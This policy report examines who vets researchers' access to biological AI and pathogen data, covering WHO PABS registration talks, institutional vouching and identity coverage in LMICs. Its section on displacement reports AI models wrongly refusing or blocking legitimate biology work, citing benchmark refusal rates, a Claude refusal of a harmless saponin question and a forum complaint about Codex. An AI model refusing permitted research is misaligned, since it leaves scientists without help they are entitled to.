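LMIC governments have themselves asked for identity checks in talks on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS), a system planned under the WHO Pandemic Agreement. WHO's members adopted the agreement in May 2025 but left the annex that would create PABS unfinished. Under PABS, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and would get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Article 12 of the agreement puts sharing pathogens and sharing benefits on an "equal footing".

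In December 2025, more than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts for everyone who receives samples or sequences. Their proposals also included user registration and agreements that users would accept before seeing data, according to *Concerns Over Bureau's Text on PABS Annex*, a critique of the chairs' later draft. The South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries set up and govern, argues in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System Implementing the Equal Footing Requirement* (2026) that without registration, nobody can tell who took a sequence, what they wanted it for or whether they owe anything in return.

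The main purpose of tracing access is therefore to enforce benefit sharing, since a company that downloads a sequence anonymously and develops a vaccine from it can deny having used the data. Security is a second purpose. The South Centre's *SC comments on EU Proposal on PABS of 17 October 2025* (2025) objects that the European Union's plan would not trace access to sequences, which would weaken efforts to "prevent misuse" as well as benefit sharing.

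The European Union, Norway, Japan and Switzerland are among the opponents of registration. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026), in *WHO: User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS*, report that these governments cite technical constraints. They asked the managers of sequence databases to brief the other negotiators, which led to several hours of discussion on 7 and 8 July 2026. Managers of the three large open databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, objected to policing their users. They and the managers of Pathoplexus, a newer database, suggested using AI to search patents, regulatory filings and publications for sequence identification numbers, but agreed that this would be difficult.

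GISAID offered to help and demonstrated an access token for the system. Pathoplexus was willing to support a WHO facility with or without registration, if the arrangement fitted its values. Several developing-country delegates concluded that registration was feasible and that the obstacle was political. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant write for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that supports registration, and most of their informants are unnamed. GISAID's operation supports the claim that registration is feasible, since it registers the users of a very large database. It is harder to say how much registration would burden databases whose users are accustomed to downloading everything anonymously in bulk.

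Love (2026) shares the aim of fair access to medicines but argues against registration in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, written for Knowledge Ecology International, a nonprofit that campaigns on access to medical products. He thinks that withholding data gives countries little leverage because a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere, and that linking access to equity provisions would slow the collaboration that produces vaccines. He would have governments impose benefit-sharing duties when they authorise or buy a product, without needing to prove which sequence the manufacturer used.

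If Love is right about leverage, LMIC governments could not expect to trade their sequences for access to biological AI, because a developer could train its model on copies from another source. Love's alternative is for these governments to require AI companies to offer fair vetting to local scientists as a condition of selling services in the country. This might work for India, because companies want its customers, but probably not for Malawi, because a company that objected would lose little by leaving.

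The outcome of the talks now depends partly on where the data would be kept. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the Africa Group's "Federated Model" with the European Union's "Hybrid Model". Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised databases and binding contracts. They differ on who holds the samples and data, the terms on which holders may share them, and when a user owes benefits.

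Negotiators have not settled the matter, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, gave them another year. The seventh round, in July, left registration unresolved, and Third World Network reported that negotiators had not agreed that tracking numbers attached to sequences could replace it. The September round also ended without consensus, though delegates said positions were converging (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After the ninth round, in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for the annex. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* lists further rounds in January, February and March. Countries cannot start signing the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is finished.

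Countries' positions in these talks are about sequences, not access to AI. Developing countries mostly supply the sequences, whereas they would mostly be applicants for a restricted model. Still, a government that wants every user of its virus sequences to register would find it awkward to object to an AI developer that asks for names. It could more consistently object to a developer that wrote the terms alone, applied them unevenly or gave nothing in return.

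Registration also requires less than vetting. As reported, the proposals would identify users and bind them to terms without requiring a publication record or a biosafety committee. Applicant B could register with a national identity card. Support for registration in Geneva therefore does not imply support for the standing and project checks, which B would find much harder to pass.

### The letter of 10 February 2026

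One group of campaigners has asked for identity checks on security grounds. In *WHO: Scientists Warn of Critical Biosecurity Gaps in Pandemic Agreement*, Third World Network (2026) published a letter dated 10 February about the draft annex. The signatories argue that AI and synthetic biology have made sequence data more dangerous, because someone who has a genome can order DNA and build the virus without receiving a sample. They are deeply concerned about opposition to user registration and reject the claim that open science requires anonymity.

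They want the annex to:

- identify every recipient of samples or sequences, with verified identities, and bind them by contract to minimum safety and security duties;
- make laboratories and databases accountable to WHO's member states and have them keep transparent logs of access and use;
- require users to report laboratory accidents, infections and breaches of computer security;
- require reports to WHO of research that makes a pathogen more harmful or more likely to cause a pandemic.

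The signatories also criticise the draft for leaving security to national governments. They expect this to produce uneven protection and to enable "arbitrary or politically motivated restrictions on legitimate science". They do not name a country or a case, but American rules that bar scientists by nationality would be an obvious example.

The letter is useful to anyone who wants an international operator because it combines strict identification with distrust of individual states. But no LMIC government signed it. The signatories are scientists, scientific organisations and civil society groups, many of them European. The four people who signed as individuals have or had posts in Switzerland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Spain. Groups from the Global South also signed, including the African Centre for Biodiversity, the Biodiversity and Biosafety Association of Kenya, IT for Change from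 India, and Third World Network itself, which is headquartered in Malaysia.

The requests would do little for the distribution of access. A four-person laboratory would have more reports to file and more computer security to maintain, much as it would under OpenAI's terms. Accountability to WHO's members would make it harder for one government to act alone, but it would not remove politics, because those members are governments and some of them would be the ones restricting science.

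### Indian and African arguments for local control

Others in the Global South want decisions made closer to the laboratory. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) transcribes a panel held on 20 February, at which a biosecurity specialist whom the moderator called Surya said that "one authority sitting somewhere in Delhi and trying to do everything" would not work. He described Indian science as vibrant but very uneven, and wanted to strengthen the biosafety and information-security offices that some institutions already have to handle risks from AI. He said he was not an AI expert. His remarks are one specialist's opinion about oversight inside India, and he did not propose a system for deciding which foreigners may use a model.

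Local oversight would suit a university with a capable biosafety officer who knows the applicant. It could make things worse for Applicant A, whose university has no registered committee. Surya himself said that only "some places" have such officers and that India needs to train more people. Decentralised vetting would need a fallback for laboratories without a biosafety office, or it would favour the institutions that already find paperwork easiest.

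Another panellist, whom the moderator called P.T., supported tiered access and "know your customer" checks, and wanted credentialed researchers to get models without the usual safeguards where defensive work required it. But P.T. said that rules which equate open source with danger make "a huge mistake", because laboratories with few resources depend on open tools. This objection concerns how access is distributed. It is compatible with vetting for a few dangerous models, but less so with the letter's demand that every user of sequence data have a verified identity.

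African governments have proposed a different form of decentralisation. Algeria presented the Federated Model at WHO's November round on behalf of the African Group. Under this model, states or regions would keep control of pathogen samples and data, and a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or a regional hub on access and another with WHO on benefit sharing, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, which relays a report from Health Policy Watch.

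Applied to biological AI, this would suggest regional hubs that decide which local scientists may use a model, although the African Group has not proposed them. Such hubs would resemble the regional computing centres that CEPI plans, and would leave governments with much of the control that the February letter's signatories distrust. A discussion at CEPI's Nairobi workshop, which included African participants, favoured representative governance and decisions that take context into account. A regional hub could provide these only if its members were willing to overrule their own governments.

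India's government does not fit a simple division between North and South. It belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the Australia Group, and it abstained on all three of China's resolutions. In August 2025 it introduced a paper written with the United States on national controls under the biological treaty. *Revised Statement by India on Working Paper on National Implementation* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) warns that scientific advances "lower the barriers for misuse" and that terrorists may have greater access to biological knowledge than ever. An Indian official could agree with an American official that strict checks are needed, while a scientist at a small Indian college might worry about failing them.

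Many governments have yet to take a position. NTI's *Risky Business*, written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, assessed 141 countries in the Global South. Only 27%, or about 38 countries, had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies addressed biosecurity, though some countries may have adopted strategies since. NTI, an American organisation, encourages these governments to press for stronger regulation in the countries where developers build AI, provided that the rules don't hinder health research. A seat on a governing board is less useful to a country that has no staff to prepare for the meetings.

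### Which operator would answer which objection

The table compares the operators on each complaint. It assumes that each one works about as well as its supporters hope.

| Operator | Distribution: would more LMIC scientists get in? | Procedure: would they have a say in the rules? | History: would supplier states lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Only if it dropped its location and nationality rules | No vote | No |
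| Researcher's own government, with mutual recognition | Yes, in countries that can run a scheme | Through their government, if it listens to them | Partly, because the host country chooses whose certificates to accept |
| AI company | Yes, in supported countries, if it subsidises access | Advice at most | No, because export law still binds the company |
| Nonprofit or international body | Yes, if it has money and accepts varied evidence | Yes, if LMIC members have votes | Partly, because its suppliers remain under national law |

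Companies offer more on distribution than on procedure, where they offer little. Anthropic's free seats and OpenAI's subsidised biodefence programme could reach laboratories in LMICs long before diplomats reach an agreement. A scientist who needs to analyse an outbreak this month may reasonably care more about getting access quickly than about who sits on the company's board. But the company can end these benefits whenever it wants, and researchers have no vote with which to stop it.

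A nonprofit operator has the best chance of answering the procedural complaint, but nonprofit status alone is not enough. GISAID's governing bodies had no African members when researchers examined them, and CEPI has not yet said how LMIC scientists will share in decisions about its engine. A company could do better than either if it gave an outside board with LMIC members the power to overturn refusals. No major AI company appears to have done this for its biology programmes.

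Vetting by a researcher's own government would satisfy many diplomats, because it respects sovereignty and gives the state a say in who gets access. It might not satisfy scientists whom their government distrusts, because they could lose access even though their country is represented.

No operator fully answers the historical complaint. Governments made the promise in Article X, so a company that refuses a Nigerian virologist does not break the treaty. Diplomats can raise a refused export licence at a meeting of the treaty's members, but they have no comparable forum for a refusal by OpenAI. Moving vetting from the US government to a company could leave American control largely in place while making it harder to challenge.

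An international body would give more countries a say in who gets access, but it could not force a company to supply its model. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, left WHO in January 2026, so an operator accountable to WHO's members would not be accountable to the government with the most power over its models. If the operator hosted several models from different countries, it could keep running after losing one supplier, but it would have to assess the risks of each model separately.

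The Non-Aligned Movement asked for rules that all the treaty's members negotiate, which does not require a new operator. Governments could agree on the permissible grounds for excluding a researcher and leave companies, universities or nonprofits to apply them. That would address the historical complaint more directly than changing the operator, provided that the United States and other suppliers accepted the result. Negotiating the rules would also be slow. WHO's members have held nine rounds of talks on an annex that still doesn't settle whether a database must register its users, whereas AI companies have rewritten their access rules within months.

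## Whether the operator or the proof it demands does the excluding

If governments could agree on the grounds for refusing a researcher and let any operator apply them, the choice of operator would matter less. This assumes that the rules are the main reason researchers are excluded. On one view they are, because a ministry, a company or a foundation that requires affiliation with a recognised institution will turn away the same independent bioinformatician. The opposing view is that operators have little freedom over their rules, because sanctions law, fear of a lawsuit or a public-health mandate determines what they ask for and how strictly they judge the answers.

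Access rules include requirements, which an applicant can meet with evidence such as a staff card or a grant letter, and bars, such as a rule against serving anyone in Iran, which apply whatever evidence the applicant produces.

### Changing the operator, then the criteria

Suppose four operators offer the same hosted level 4 tool and adopt the NTI framework's affiliation and standing checks word for word. Each must still obey the laws that apply to it and has its own worries about money and blame. The table shows the likely results for the three invented applicants.

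| Operator | Applicant A, virologist in Nigeria | Applicant B, independent bioinformatician in Kenya | Applicant C, university scientist in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government body | Passes | Depends on the reviewer | Refused, unless the government makes an exception to its sanctions |
| US AI company | Passes while Nigeria is a supported country | Depends on the reviewer, with liability a reason to refuse | Refused under sanctions and the country list |
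| Nonprofit outside the United States | Passes | Depends on the reviewer, with its mission a reason to approve | Passes the checks, but needs a supplier that may serve Iran |
| Applicant's own government | Passes | Depends on the reviewer, who can consult local records | Passes the checks, but a foreign host may ignore the result |

Changing the operator makes little difference to Applicant A, who has enough evidence for both checks. For Applicant C, who also has the evidence but is still barred, the operator is almost the only thing that matters. Applicant B falls between them. The checks leave B's case to the reviewer's judgement, so a nervous company and a foundation that counts wrongful refusals as failures could read the same sentence and reach opposite decisions.

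The reverse test, which holds the operator fixed and changes the criteria, has real cases. NIH ran the same genomic repositories before and after April 2025, but its new country rule cut off institutions in six countries. The US pathogen program could not approve a Syrian scientist on a visa until the State Department took Syria off its list. Google DeepMind lets anyone query a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but only people who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the model's weights, as Carter and Butchello report.

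These cases show that who gets access can depend on the criteria even when the operator stays the same. But operators are not interchangeable, because NIH and the pathogen program had national-interest reasons for their country rules that a vaccine foundation would not share. The operator often explains why a criterion exists, even when the criterion is what excludes the applicant. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by sending matched applications to several operators and comparing the replies.

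### Vouching by universities

Feldman and colleagues would move most of the burden of proof from the researcher to the researcher's institution. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The researcher asks their own institution for access instead of applying to the model's host.
2. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role and judges whether the proposed use is legitimate.
3. It also checks that the researcher is not on a government exclusion list and then vouches for them, which makes it answerable for the vetting.
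4. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts and grants access on their word.
5. The host screens what the model produces and watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

"Institution" here covers universities, government laboratories, nonprofit institutes, research hospitals and company research divisions. The exclusion lists are all American: the Treasury's sanctions list, the State Department's list of terrorist organisations and the Commerce Department's list of restricted organisations. They name particular people and bodies, so an Iranian scientist would not fail this step merely for being Iranian. But an operator in Nairobi that adopted the criteria as written would be applying US government policy.

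Hosts decide for themselves which institutions to trust. Feldman and colleagues suggest four signals: an institutional biosafety committee, US federal research funding that comes with oversight, a record of compliance, and an existing relationship with the host. A host would ask for little proof before giving access to a small protein model, and much more before giving access to a model that can design whole genomes. Feldman and colleagues expect that, in practice, only institutions with proven oversight would get access to the genome-design model.

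They give several reasons to think researchers would accept this. Scientists already get institutional approval for grants and laboratory protocols, so one more request adds little work. Most biological designs are useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, which usually requires an affiliation or a formal collaboration anyway. They also see little reason for people without an institution to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic agent, since these people are not doing cutting-edge research.

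An outsider could still get access, because an institution may sponsor visiting scholars, collaborators and independent researchers. The sponsor submits the request, vets the person and the project, and remains responsible for oversight. If the outsider misuses the tool, the sponsor's standing with hosts suffers.

A university like Applicant A's would struggle to show the four signals. It has no registered committee and may never have held an American grant. It cannot build a record of compliance until a host gives it access, and universities that already buy the host's services can most easily show an existing relationship. The list is only a suggestion, so a host could choose other signals. But a host that required all four would exclude A's whole university, including colleagues with excellent individual records.

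Sponsorship also has a weakness, because the sponsor can lose more than it gains. Suppose a Kenyan university has 60 researchers using a restricted model and Applicant B asks it for sponsorship. One incident would damage the university's reputation, and repeated incidents could end access for all 60. The university gains little if B does good work, so a cautious registrar would refuse. Feldman and colleagues propose treating an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further signal of risk, but the refusal might mean only that the registrar had no lawyer to consult. Still, vouching is worth more when the sponsor has some exposure, because a sponsor with nothing to lose could vouch for anyone.

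The argument from laboratory work is strong for people who design proteins but weaker for people like B, because a bioinformatician who compares virus genomes during an outbreak may never need a laboratory. Feldman and colleagues also point out that banks verify every customer and payments still flow around the world. But payment volumes cover only people who have accounts, so they provide little information about anyone the checks kept out.

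### Which institutions the usual evidence favours

Carter and Butchello warn of bias towards established institutions, a concern that applies particularly to newer, poorer or unconventional organisations in the Global South. Multiple interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and companies that synthesise DNA to order have the same concern about their own customer checks. This is expert opinion from people who have designed or run access schemes. It includes no refusal rates, so it is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

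The bias can arise even without a rule meant to exclude anyone. One case study describes a small foundation that shares biological datasets with AI developers. It has worked mostly with people it already knows, so it has not felt a need for formal checks. This informal arrangement is easy for everyone involved, but it would not help a capable group in Kampala that nobody at the foundation has met.

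A more formal proposal concerns the data used to train biological AI. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort newly created pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). BDL-0, which covers the vast majority of biological data, has no access restrictions. The others add checks:

- BDL-1 includes sequences and protein structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Users get managed access, and the provider logs what they do.
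- BDL-2 includes data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics. Users need accredited identities and a physical security key.
- BDL-3 includes data on how transmissible or virulent human viruses are. Someone must approve the intended use.
- BDL-4 includes data on virus variants with enhanced abilities of that kind. Users go through pre-screening, and the technical controls include facial recognition.

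Here, as in the NTI framework, identity accreditation comes before project approval. How many people it would exclude depends on what an accreditor accepts, which the proposal does not specify. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour secure computing environments where approved users run their code without taking the data away. Researchers and their institutions both need approval through a data access agreement, so Applicant B would again have difficulty finding an institution. Monitoring could also flag a user who connects from an unexpected country, which helps protect against stolen passwords but would inconvenience a scientist who travels between Lagos and a partner laboratory in Dakar.

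Some parts of the plan would help smaller laboratories. Congress would fund a shared secure platform so that these laboratories could comply, and officials would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so a virologist in the middle of an epidemic would not have to wait for clearance. The subsidy is less certain to reach LMICs, because Congress has little reason to pay for foreign laboratories' computing.

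Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for local, subjective decisions, so that officials treat similar cases the same way. Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted room for judgement. Under precise rules, the choice of operator matters less because any operator would reach the same answer, but a badly chosen rule would exclude the same people everywhere. Flexible rules can accommodate an unusual applicant, though decisions then depend more on the habits and fears of whoever applies them.

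### How many people lack the papers

Official identification is the easiest gap to measure. The World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, based on 2024 data, estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. More than half are children whose births were never registered. Among adults, coverage is close to universal in most regions but about 80% in Sub-Saharan Africa, and below 70% in nine countries there. In Niger, men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have an ID.

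Those figures exaggerate the problem for biologists. A working scientist has usually needed an identity document to enrol at a university or draw a salary, and the World Bank finds that people who are poor, rural or less educated are more likely to lack one. Refugees who left their papers behind are an exception. But asking for an ordinary identity card excludes fewer researchers than most other requirements an operator could set.

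The kind of ID matters more. In 2024, 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID that works for online transactions. In the surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults said they had it, from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. An operator that relied on automated checks of digital IDs would exclude far more people than one that let applicants show a card on a video call, though both could describe their rule as "government-issued ID".

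Affiliation is harder to measure. One indicator is eduGAIN, a service that lets people sign in to outside websites with their university accounts. The university confirms who they are, so the website doesn't have to check a staff card or guess whether an email domain is genuine. GÉANT's *Five new African members join eduGAIN!* (2025) counted 14 African countries in April 2025, including Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia. About 40 African countries therefore had no national federation, the body that connects a country's institutions to the service. A regional federation, eduID.africa, accepts institutions from those countries. By December, eduGAIN had 83 federations and 6,184 identity providers, the systems that confirm users (Vaghetti, *eduGAIN Update*, 2025).

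Membership of a federation says little about a particular university. eduGAIN's *Participants* page gives these numbers of identity providers for late October 2025:

| Country | Identity providers in eduGAIN |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1 |
| Ethiopia | 1 |
| Iran | 2 |
| Kenya | 8 |
| Ghana | 17 |
| South Africa | 29 |
| India | 266 |
| Uganda | 296 |
| United States | 580 |

These numbers don't measure coverage, because a single national system can serve many institutions. Norway also has just one provider, and Uganda has 37 times as many providers as Kenya but not 37 times as many universities. Still, Nigeria has more than 200 universities, and a second Nigerian federation was only a candidate for membership. An operator that accepted only eduGAIN logins would probably turn away most Nigerian virologists. Some members of European university alliances are outside eduGAIN too (Tück, 2026), so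 the gap is not confined to LMICs.

Iran's two login providers are a useful test of the view that the operator does the excluding. If Applicant C's university runs one of them, C can prove an academic post with a login that services around the world accept, but an American company would still have to turn C away. Better proof would therefore not help C, though it would solve the problem for many Nigerians.

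Biosafety oversight has the weakest data. The 2021 Global Health Security Index, which NTI helps to produce, reported that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, which is work that could be misused to cause harm. Only about a dozen of the 195 countries had any, so many high-income countries must have lacked it too. That figure is five years old and covers national rules, not university committees. WHO's voluntary reviews of outbreak readiness also score biosafety by country, so they cannot show whether a given university has a committee. An operator that requires a committee would therefore exclude an unknown number of institutions.

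### What DNA orders and genomic data add

DNA-synthesis companies have more practice than anyone else at vetting biologists they have never met. They check that a customer buying harmless DNA is affiliated with an institution. For riskier orders, they often also want proof that the institution is legitimate and approval from its biosafety officer. They have reason to be stricter than an AI host because they ship a physical product rather than information.

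The cost of this screening helps explain who has trouble. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that screening tools are generally fairly cheap, whereas reviewing flagged or ambiguous orders takes highly skilled staff. A customer at a famous university passes the automated check, but one at a little-known institute in Bolivia is more likely to need a person to look up the institute, and a company may decide that a small order isn't worth the time. Both customers must provide the same proof, but the company's budget determines whether anyone examines the second customer's evidence.

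Some synthesis companies outsource all of their screening to "compliance in a box" services. If several AI companies did the same, a researcher refused by one could apply to another and face the same vendor's criteria. Applicants would then have fewer separate chances than the number of operators suggests.

Chew, a student developer at Cornell University, argues that repeated reviews place an extra burden on independent and poorly funded researchers. That seems likely, but there is no public count of how often synthesis companies refuse customers in LMICs, so experience with DNA screening suggests that the burden exists but does not show how large its effect is.

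Evidence about one operator comes from the NIH, whose employees sit on committees that decide who may see sensitive human genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the committees can take months, and scientists have complained of decisions that seemed arbitrary, obscure or aimed at blocking unpopular lines of research. Appeals are difficult or impossible. These complaints are about how the operator behaves, not the documents it requires, and they suggest that a complete application may not get a fair or timely answer. The complaints are not broken down by country. A delay of several months probably harms a visiting fellow on a one-year grant more than a permanent professor, and researchers from LMICs may more often hold such short-term positions, but nobody has measured this.

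### Substitutes for the standard papers

Professional certification could replace some of the evidence that a biosafety committee provides. The International Federation of Biosafety Associations certifies individuals who pass an examination, and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, runs a regional training and certification programme for biosafety and biosecurity staff. A certificate shows that its holder knows how to handle organisms safely, but not what they plan to do with an AI model or whether anyone supervises them. Earning one also requires a course, a fee and time away from work. Laboratories already use such certificates, but no AI developer appears to accept one as evidence for access. An operator could reasonably treat a certified virologist without a committee as less of a risk than an uncertified one. The certificate would be a poor test for a bioinformatician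 who never handles pathogens, and possibly an unnecessary hurdle.

Sponsorship relies instead on a person or body that knows the applicant and would suffer if they misbehaved. Carter and Butchello suggest that, besides universities, communities built around a common funder or purpose could support an applicant's legitimacy through membership or sponsorship. A regional network of outbreak researchers could sponsor Applicant B, but it would need staff to check B's work, and the host would first have to decide that it trusted the network. Genomics has rules that let colleagues vouch for an applicant, though one of its main services had yet to open that route. In biological AI the idea is still a proposal. Sponsorship helps people with good contacts, so an isolated researcher might lack a sponsor for the same reason they lack a grant.

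Human review lets an operator weigh evidence that an automated form would reject, though review proves nothing by itself. A reviewer can call the head of Applicant A's department or read Applicant B's published code. DNA companies already pay people to do this for ambiguous orders, so the practice is well tested, though not for fairness. It requires skilled labour, and Carter and Butchello warn that developers with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to apply even simple checks consistently. Reviewers also bring their own assumptions about which universities sound serious.

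In *Know Your Researcher Bio*, Chew (2026) proposes that a human reviewer examine an applicant's evidence once and issue a signed digital credential that records what the applicant may do and when the approval expires. AI companies and DNA suppliers could then confirm that the credential is genuine and still valid without seeing the applicant's file. The design allows for alternative evidence, and its review stage does not use nationality.

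Chew built the prototype at a hackathon in April 2026 and tried it on eight invented applicants, one of them a laboratory in the Global South with unconventional evidence. The software handled all eight as intended, but Chew says this tests the workflow and not whether real applicants would get the right decision. The design also separates the two sides of the dispute, because the credential carries an applicant's proof between operators while each operator continues to apply its own policy. Applicant A could stop sending the same documents to every company, though Applicant C would still face a sanctions rule.

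Hosted access lets an operator ask for less proof, and it has been used more than any of the other substitutes. AlphaFold 3 is available this way, and the company EvolutionaryScale offers its ESM3 protein model through an interface. Secure health-data platforms in England and the United States similarly let approved researchers run analyses without removing the records. Hosted access requires the host to provide computing and monitoring, and the user to give up some privacy. It is probably the most useful of the changes for B, who has a computer and an explanation but no employer, as long as the host does not add institutional requirements as OpenAI does.

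Appeals can correct mistakes, but they do not replace required documents. Bloomfield and colleagues want a guaranteed response time and a hearing before a neutral arbiter, and note that some US regulators already offer independent tribunals. Such a hearing requires an arbiter who understands both biology and security, and enough disclosure for the applicant to answer the case. An appeal could reverse A's rejection by a clerk who had never heard of the university, and might persuade a second reviewer to accept B's community laboratory. It could not remove a legal bar like the one C faces.

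An appeals body would also have to state which requirement each applicant had failed. If operators published those reasons by country, researchers could count how many refusals came from missing documents, from legal bars and from reviewers' doubts.

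## Whether exclusion pushes researchers to open models without screening

Even if operators published every refusal and its reason, those records would not show what the refused researchers did next. A refused researcher's move to another model, especially one with no screening, is called displacement. A common warning is that refused researchers turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. If so, strict vetting would weaken security as well as fairness, because operators could no longer see what honest users were doing.

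The warning that exclusion pushes researchers to open models without screening holds only if four conditions are met: a legitimate researcher is turned away, an open model is good enough for the work, the researcher can access or run it, and switching to it reduces oversight or raises risk. Each condition could fail independently of the others.

### Who gets refused, and by what

In 2026 a Nigerian researcher described asking three chatbots for help with a Lassa fever vaccine, after the federal government had called on scientists to develop one. The researcher's laboratory makes vaccines with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The researcher planned to use reverse vaccinology, which starts from a pathogen's genome and uses software to find fragments that the immune system is likely to recognise, and wanted to know how the variety of Lassa strains circulating in Nigeria should affect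 the choice of sequences.

ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help because parts of the request looked sensitive. DeepSeek, a model from the Chinese company of the same name, gave much more help, including with designing the fragments. The researcher was then ready to attach them to phages for testing. The account supports safeguards in principle but raises the question of whether they reduce the danger or only send people to a system with different limits.

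This case fits the warning closely, since it involves a local disease, a public request for research and a switch of model. But it is one person's account, so it can show that such a switch happens but not how often. The account doesn't give the prompts or the model versions, so nobody can repeat the test or judge how sensitive the questions were. The vaccine fragments were also untested, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek's advice was good.

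It also provides little evidence about vetting, because the chatbots' built-in safeguards restricted the answers and the researcher does not mention applying to a trusted access programme. OpenAI's biodefence programme might have accepted a Lassa vaccine project, but the researcher may not have heard of the programme or may have found it quicker to open another chatbot.

*Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, comes closer to linking exclusion with the use of open models. The user, csernab, reported that OpenAI's tools had begun to block routine work such as debugging code and summarising results. A message invited eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access. csernab thought this was open only to Americans, or hard for an individual to get, and asked whether researchers would have to move to other AI tools. The belief about Americans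 may be wrong, because OpenAI's general form states no country limit, but scientists who think they are excluded won't apply.

*BioTIER* offers a broader measure of how often safeguards stop biologists. SecureBio asked each of 52 models 542 questions, ten times each. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless questions. The main exceptions were Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and most of their mistaken refusals were on questions close to a dangerous subject.

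Those scores probably understate the problem for a working virologist. Another 149 questions covered dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering. This is SecureBio's middle category, which it would open only to verified scientists. A model that refuses to answer these questions for an unverified virologist is following SecureBio's recommendation, and the virologist must pass vetting, do without the answer or look for it elsewhere. The test used single questions and left other languages to future work, so it cannot show whether scientists writing in French or Portuguese are refused more often.

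Refusal rates also change quickly. SecureBio tested four models in the spring of 2026 and again on 2 July. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the risky questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. A survey of displaced researchers could therefore be out of date within weeks. Gemini's answers to the harmless questions hardly changed, which is evidence that a developer can tighten safeguards without driving honest users away. Beam, a newer model, refused 64.6% of the risky questions and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

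### Whether an open model is good enough

Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick make the most direct comparison in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote a question about clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find the cause of an infection. These samples usually contain far more human DNA than microbial DNA. One way to remove the human DNA is to add saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells, and an enzyme that destroys the DNA they release. Quick asked how saponin acts on mammalian cell membranes and why the method works best in very salty conditions.

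Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The other models searched the literature and wrote reports, which Quick graded.

| Model | Effort setting | Grade | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | Maximum | 85% | $0.99 | 27 min |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Maximum | 85% | $0.05 | 3 min 27 s |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | Maximum | 75% | $0.36 | 4 min 34 s |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | High | 75% | $2.15 | 7 min 22 s |
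| Kimi K3 (open) | High | 75% | $0.61 | 19 min 9 s |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | High | 70% | $0.30 | 9 min 10 s |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (open) | High | 70% | $0.07 | 14 min 7 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | High | 60% | $0.04 | 4 min 1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | High | Refused | $0.02 | Not given |

Constantinides and Quick conclude that open models gave answers of Opus quality for a few pennies. That is fair for DeepSeek, but Kimi cost nearly a dollar at its maximum setting. The two highest grades went to open models at maximum effort, while Opus 5 ran at high effort. When every model ran at high effort, Opus 5 tied with Kimi for first place and DeepSeek came last among the models that answered.

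The comparison used one prompt and one grader, and Quick wrote the question himself, so it cannot rank the models. It does show that a current closed model can refuse a laboratory chemistry question that several open models answer competently. Constantinides and Quick found the factual accuracy very high throughout. The weaker answers mostly left out contradictions in the published studies, which an expert would catch more easily than a student.

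It also shows that a refused researcher need not switch to another company's models, because Opus 5, the older Anthropic model, answered the question that Opus 5.5 refused. bede.im describes Claude's safeguards as erratic, even within a single model release, so asking the same model again later could also work. As in the Lassa case, the refusal came from a model's safeguards, not a failed application, and Constantinides and Quick do not say that they had applied for vetted access. Quick works at the University of Birmingham in England, so wrongful refusals also happen outside LMICs.

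General measurements suggest that open models are a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap on its combined index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show.

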